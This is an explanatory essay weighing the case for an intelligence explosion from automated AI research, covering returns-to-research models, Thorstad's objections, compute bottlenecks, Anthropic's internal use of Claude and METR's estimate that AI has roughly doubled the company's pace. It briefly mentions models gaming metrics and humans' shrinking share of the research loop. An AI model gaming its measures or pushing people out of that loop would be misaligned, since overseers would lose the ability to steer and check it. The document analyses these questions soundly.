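| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 |

As in Solomonoff's argument about computer speed, all the hyperbolic doublings fit into a finite time, here two years.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) stresses that exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 350 years. He takes the hypothesis to require growth that is very fast and long-lasting, and he doubts that machine intelligence will grow like that.

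### More researchers against harder problems

Economists often model research with a formula like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency (how much AI work a given set of chips can do), R is research effort, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they are only 68 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time A doubles.

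Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed set of chips. Whenever A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call r the returns to research. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so we can try to estimate it from human research before AI takes over that work.

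Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, months in total. If β is 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing down.

| | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
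|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| β = 1 (r = 1) | 10 months | 20 months |
| β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) | 25 months | nearly 14 years |

Research gets harder in all three cases. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month, with two papers needed to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, each doubling is faster than the last, and the whole infinite series takes eight months.

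### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions the growth after that. His most general reason is that sustained growth on this scale would be so unusual that we should think it unlikely without very strong evidence. Many AI researchers seem to agree. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

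A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, objected that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, so more such growth would not be extraordinary. That record supports the objection only a little, because von Foerster's population curve also fit a very long record before it failed.

Thorstad has more evidence for his claim that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took about eighteen times as much research effort by the end of the period.

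Even so, r was above 1 in this case. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in that time. An eighteenfold rise in effort is just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings in chip capacity. Forethought gives similar estimates of r for hardware, between about 5 and 7, though these may be too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as on researchers. Chip research got much harder, but it would still have accelerated if chips had been able to do all the work themselves. The commenter on the digest made the general point that each doubling can be harder than the last and still arrive sooner if research output grows faster than the difficulty.

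Bottlenecks are Thorstad's third reason. If nine-tenths of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s)

When s is 10, the whole process is 5.3 times faster, and when s is 100, it is 9.2 times faster. However large s gets, the process can never be more than ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, but the limit of ten holds only while the slow part remains a tenth of the original work. If AI learns to do most of that part too, leaving only a hundredth of the original work, the limit rises to a hundred.

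In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as many tasks that can't fully replace one another, with people doing those that AI can't. In this model, an intelligence explosion is possible even if people always have some tasks left, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. He estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. On his central figures, that is more than fast enough for an explosion, but the range of uncertainty includes values that are too slow.

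Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly. They are less of an obstacle to an explosion in software, which could happen on existing chips, though physics must also limit what any program can do on a given chip.

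His last reason is that exponential increases in computing have brought, at best, linear gains in performance. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

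How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every extra 400 Elo rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now has one. It measures the length of the software and research tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. But computing also grew exponentially over that period, and he attributes slightly less than half of the growth in task length to better software. The trend therefore does not show what software could achieve without growth in computing.

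### Turing again, and Bostrom's equation

Thorstad also argues that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion don't meet the burden of proof he sets. Chalmers uses Turing as an example to support the proportionality thesis. Thorstad objects that Turing worked when computing had barely begun and many easy discoveries remained. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with skill in design, and says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but less able to design intelligent machines.

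Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI with intelligence I does the work, so that optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that the rate is proportional to I².

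He bases this assumption on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Allowing for better software too, he supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months while the effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold and that intelligence didn't double along with the hardware.

Thorstad's first answer is weaker than it looks. Twenty-one doublings multiply capacity by about two million, so if effort rose only eighteenfold, each additional unit of capacity still took far less effort than before, and Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. The second is much stronger, because a machine with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent, and nobody has shown that it is twice as good at designing its successor.

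Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, feed an AI more data or run it on faster hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, which Thorstad regards as a hope without evidence.

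### What the data on AI software show

The best reply to Thorstad would be a reliable measurement of r for AI software. Forethought put r at roughly 1 to 4, partly because the efficiency of image-recognition programs had doubled about every nine months, while the research effort behind them had grown more slowly. The estimate allows for gains that don't show up in efficiency data, such as new abilities. For an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

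Epoch AI's researchers made several of the other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, which has the best data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025) covered three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The ranges below are 90 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95 per cent intervals for the other estimates.

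| Field | Estimate by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Language models, the cost of training them | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1, and it depends on how one counts research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language models. That count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers of a network and came largely from work on images. When they instead measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing, their figures give an r just under 1, about half the estimate from papers.

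Most studies also measure how efficiently models are trained, because the data on training are better, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how much computing power each one needs to run. Tadepalli relied mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. He estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, only slightly faster than the number of research staff. When he drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to support a precise estimate. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

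If r is well above 1, progress could speed up quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which most versions of the model rule out. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

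The formula also may not hold. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so taken literally it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

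### Whether scarce chips would hold back AI researchers

AI researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. The calculation of r above includes only the chips they run on. If the number of chips for experiments is fixed, a million AI researchers may be able to run few more experiments than a thousand could.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middling case in which research effort R depends on computing for experiments, K, and on the number of researchers, L:

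R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

The exponents reflect an estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. If K is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers produce only ten times as much effective research. This divides r by three, so even the highest estimate in the table falls to 0.63, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

The outcome depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price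 changes by one per cent. If σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole process.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough to allow an explosion. But the leading models were much larger in 2024 than in 2014, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of those models, instead of raw computing, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

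Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption determines how many large experiments a company could run in any year, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Forethought offered two replies to the worry about chips. The first is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to keep pace with the leading model, because the same improvement in software lets companies train a more powerful model on the chips they have. The second reply, that small experiments can stand in for large ones, is more promising. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's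 properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. However, some ideas bring large gains only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains when computing is limited.

The dispute was still open in 2026. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on computing mixed. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49 per cent figure does not reflect any shortage of computing for running them. Ho and Whitfill would like someone to test how much researchers' progress depends on computing by assigning them random computing budgets.

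### A slower or lower rise

Training may also impose a delay that no number of researchers can remove, since it can take three months or more to train a leading model. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes three months and a system of ability A builds one of ability A + A², ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and passes three million three months later. It never becomes infinite, but growth this fast would still concern anyone worried about an explosion.

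Every explosion must also end, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches the limit of what the chips allow. Nobody knows how far off that limit is. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that efficiency could still improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude. Even at the low end, a million copies could run on the chips that one copy needs now.

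If r is already below 1, progress slows down, but the formula has no ceiling. When β is 1.25, efficiency eventually grows as the fourth power of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology in general. Even though r is then only 0.31, it projects more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade if AI adds rapidly to the number of researchers.

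Efficiency is different from intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, so even a rapid rise in A might not produce a superintelligence. Superintelligence also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so it could still arise if A grows slowly.

Thorstad's reasons make it reasonable to expect that improvement will be slower than Good imagined, or will level off sooner, but he says they don't make a singularity physically impossible. Falling research productivity also can't show that improvement will level off close to human ability, so it doesn't rule out superintelligence.

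## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The published estimates of r, the returns to research, come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a good deal of it, so we can also look for the feedback loop directly.

The loop exists only if AI systems do research tasks, research as a whole goes faster as a result, and the speed-up grows as the systems improve. Plenty of evidence shows that AI does research tasks, but it doesn't establish the other two conditions. Suppose a researcher spends a third of her week writing code, and an AI takes over all of it. She will get at most one and a half times as much done, and less if she has to wait for experiments to finish. If her whole company became twice as fast and then stayed at that pace, progress would be quicker but there would be no intelligence explosion.

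Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. At that time Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI's help with research can hardly explain the speedup, which roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

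### What Claude does at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

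Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, calculated that if researchers produce eight times as much code and each line is as good as before, then under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

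Anthropic tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap it could close between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

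### Choosing what to try

Anthropic says that its models are much weaker at deciding which goals to pursue. To track this, it collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. The best model won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April. This shows that models are improving, but not that they choose better than people, because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had gone wrong.

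*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that tested AI agents on the whole research process. Researchers gave the agents questions from papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, and the papers' writers graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the infrastructure for an experiment, but they did badly at almost everything else. They kept going with approaches that had plainly failed.

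Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Anthropic says Claude is good at that kind of work. This is a fair description of much AI research, but judgement becomes more valuable when experiments are easy to write and take a lot of computing power to run. An agent that can propose a thousand experiments a day still needs to know which ten are worth running.

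### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The best evidence on whether research as a whole has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

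Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

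METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. If Anthropic is in fact moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks things other than AI probably contributed at the start.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR's staff saw the evidence and criticised the redactions publicly, at some risk to their future access, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they also say that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted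 in several ways.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

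All these figures are for well-specified tasks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

A doubling seems modest for a company whose engineers produce eight times as much code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must speed up much more than progress does. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

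Models improve through more computing and through better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, better methods must then arrive three times as fast:

½ + (3 × ½) = 2

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. Staff there informally report a factor of about 12.

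So ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, and even this pace won't last unless AI keeps adding labour, because discoveries keep getting harder. Cotra thinks AI could add labour very quickly. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### A jump or a steeper slope

It is harder to tell whether the speed-up is growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

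dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. In that case the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of released ones, which would mean that the graph contains fewer independent points than it seems to.

Each of these fits uses straight lines. If the speed-up were itself growing, the line would keep bending upwards, but a year of data from one company is too little to show whether it does, or to rule out a slowdown. Anthropic thinks its trends are unlikely to be S-curves, because it has not yet seen them bend. As with the growth curves that Modis studied, this is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve hardly bends either.

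METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Naam's weak loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

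A loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. On the simplest reading of Naam's figure, each improvement leads to one only a tenth to a fifth of its size. If g is that fraction, the original improvement and everything that follows from it add up to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

This is 1.11 when g is 0.1 and 1.25 when g is 0.2. AI's help would then add at most a quarter to what people and new chips achieved. Naam's figure is far below most published estimates of r, though closer to those that allow for a shortage of chips.

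He expects the feedback loop to be weak for several reasons. Impressive benchmark results lead to much smaller gains in real research, maintaining the current pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to keep that pace. Cotra's arithmetic supports the last point.

Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but he wrote six weeks before METR published its assessment. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, the formula above gives a g of 0.4, since 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 2. That is twice Naam's higher figure but well below 1. However, the calculation assumes that the pace has settled at 2, and the two sides disagree about whether it has.

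Like Thorstad's argument, the claim that resources are growing faster than results depends on how one measures results. Progress on the Epoch index has followed a straight line. But the same models' results on METR's measure of task length have doubled every three to four months since 2024, as Williams notes, and doubled about every seven months before that. Neither measure directly tracks how good the models are at improving AI, which is the ability that matters for an intelligence explosion.

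### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI has become extremely good at mathematical problems whose answers a machine can check.
2. AI research has reliable checks too. For example, a new training method either lowers a model's loss on unseen text or it doesn't.
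3. So AI systems will soon be as good at AI research as the best people.
4. Better learning methods improve AI in every field, including those without such checks.
5. So automated AI research will quickly produce machines at least as good as the best human experts at everything.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies want whatever works, while mathematicians want to understand something. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was useful, so an AI that kept combining known ideas might have invented it sooner.

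The fourth step has good precedents. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers designed the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Both methods then worked far more widely. He makes the same argument to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. He agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, but expects progress in the narrow field of AI research to improve all of AI's other abilities.

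Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure that a model can't game is most of the work and requires good data. Patel suggests some measures that would be hard to game, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also cites a study he helped to fund, which found that between 2019 and 2026 better data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and generating it artificially. Neither task requires an expert in medicine or law, so an AI that could do machine-learning research could do both.

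This is a good answer about data, but the third step is still doubtful. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips, and some methods only show their value at a large scale. AI researchers can't try everything, so they have to choose well, and they chose badly in the study that Salvaggio describes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that the more agents and computing a company devotes to a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets. It predicts that AI will become central to building AI without setting off runaway self-improvement.

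### Whose self-improvement it is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. He quotes a line from a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and decide what counts as success. The "self" that improves there is a company made up of people, chips and Claude.

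A company can still be a feedback loop if people supply some of the steps, and Good's argument would work just as well. But people don't get faster when the models do. If they keep a fixed share of the work, they will eventually limit the pace, so the pace depends on whether their share keeps shrinking. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26 per cent in August. That is a very rapid change, although Anthropic decided what counts as leading. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers told it of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

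Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. Because the agents are copies of one model, they tend to settle on the same ideas. Outside checks can remove bad ideas but don't supply different ones. If a thousand copies all think of the same experiment, they contribute little more than one copy would, so adding copies would speed up research by much less than the increase in their number.

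### What forecasters expect

Well-informed people still disagree widely about the outcome. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil, who led the study of returns to research in computer chess, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027.

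Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Such errors give some reason to doubt late dates for full automation, but a forecaster who was too cautious about the Olympiad may not be too cautious about full automation.

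A median date also reveals little about how likely experts think it is that full automation will never happen. Someone whose median is 2040 gives it an even chance of happening by then, but could still think it 40 per cent likely that it never will. A survey could ask for that probability directly, and if hardly any experts took the possibility seriously, that would be some evidence against it. But nobody could confirm a forecast of "never" at any date, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed if 2027 ends without a superintelligence.
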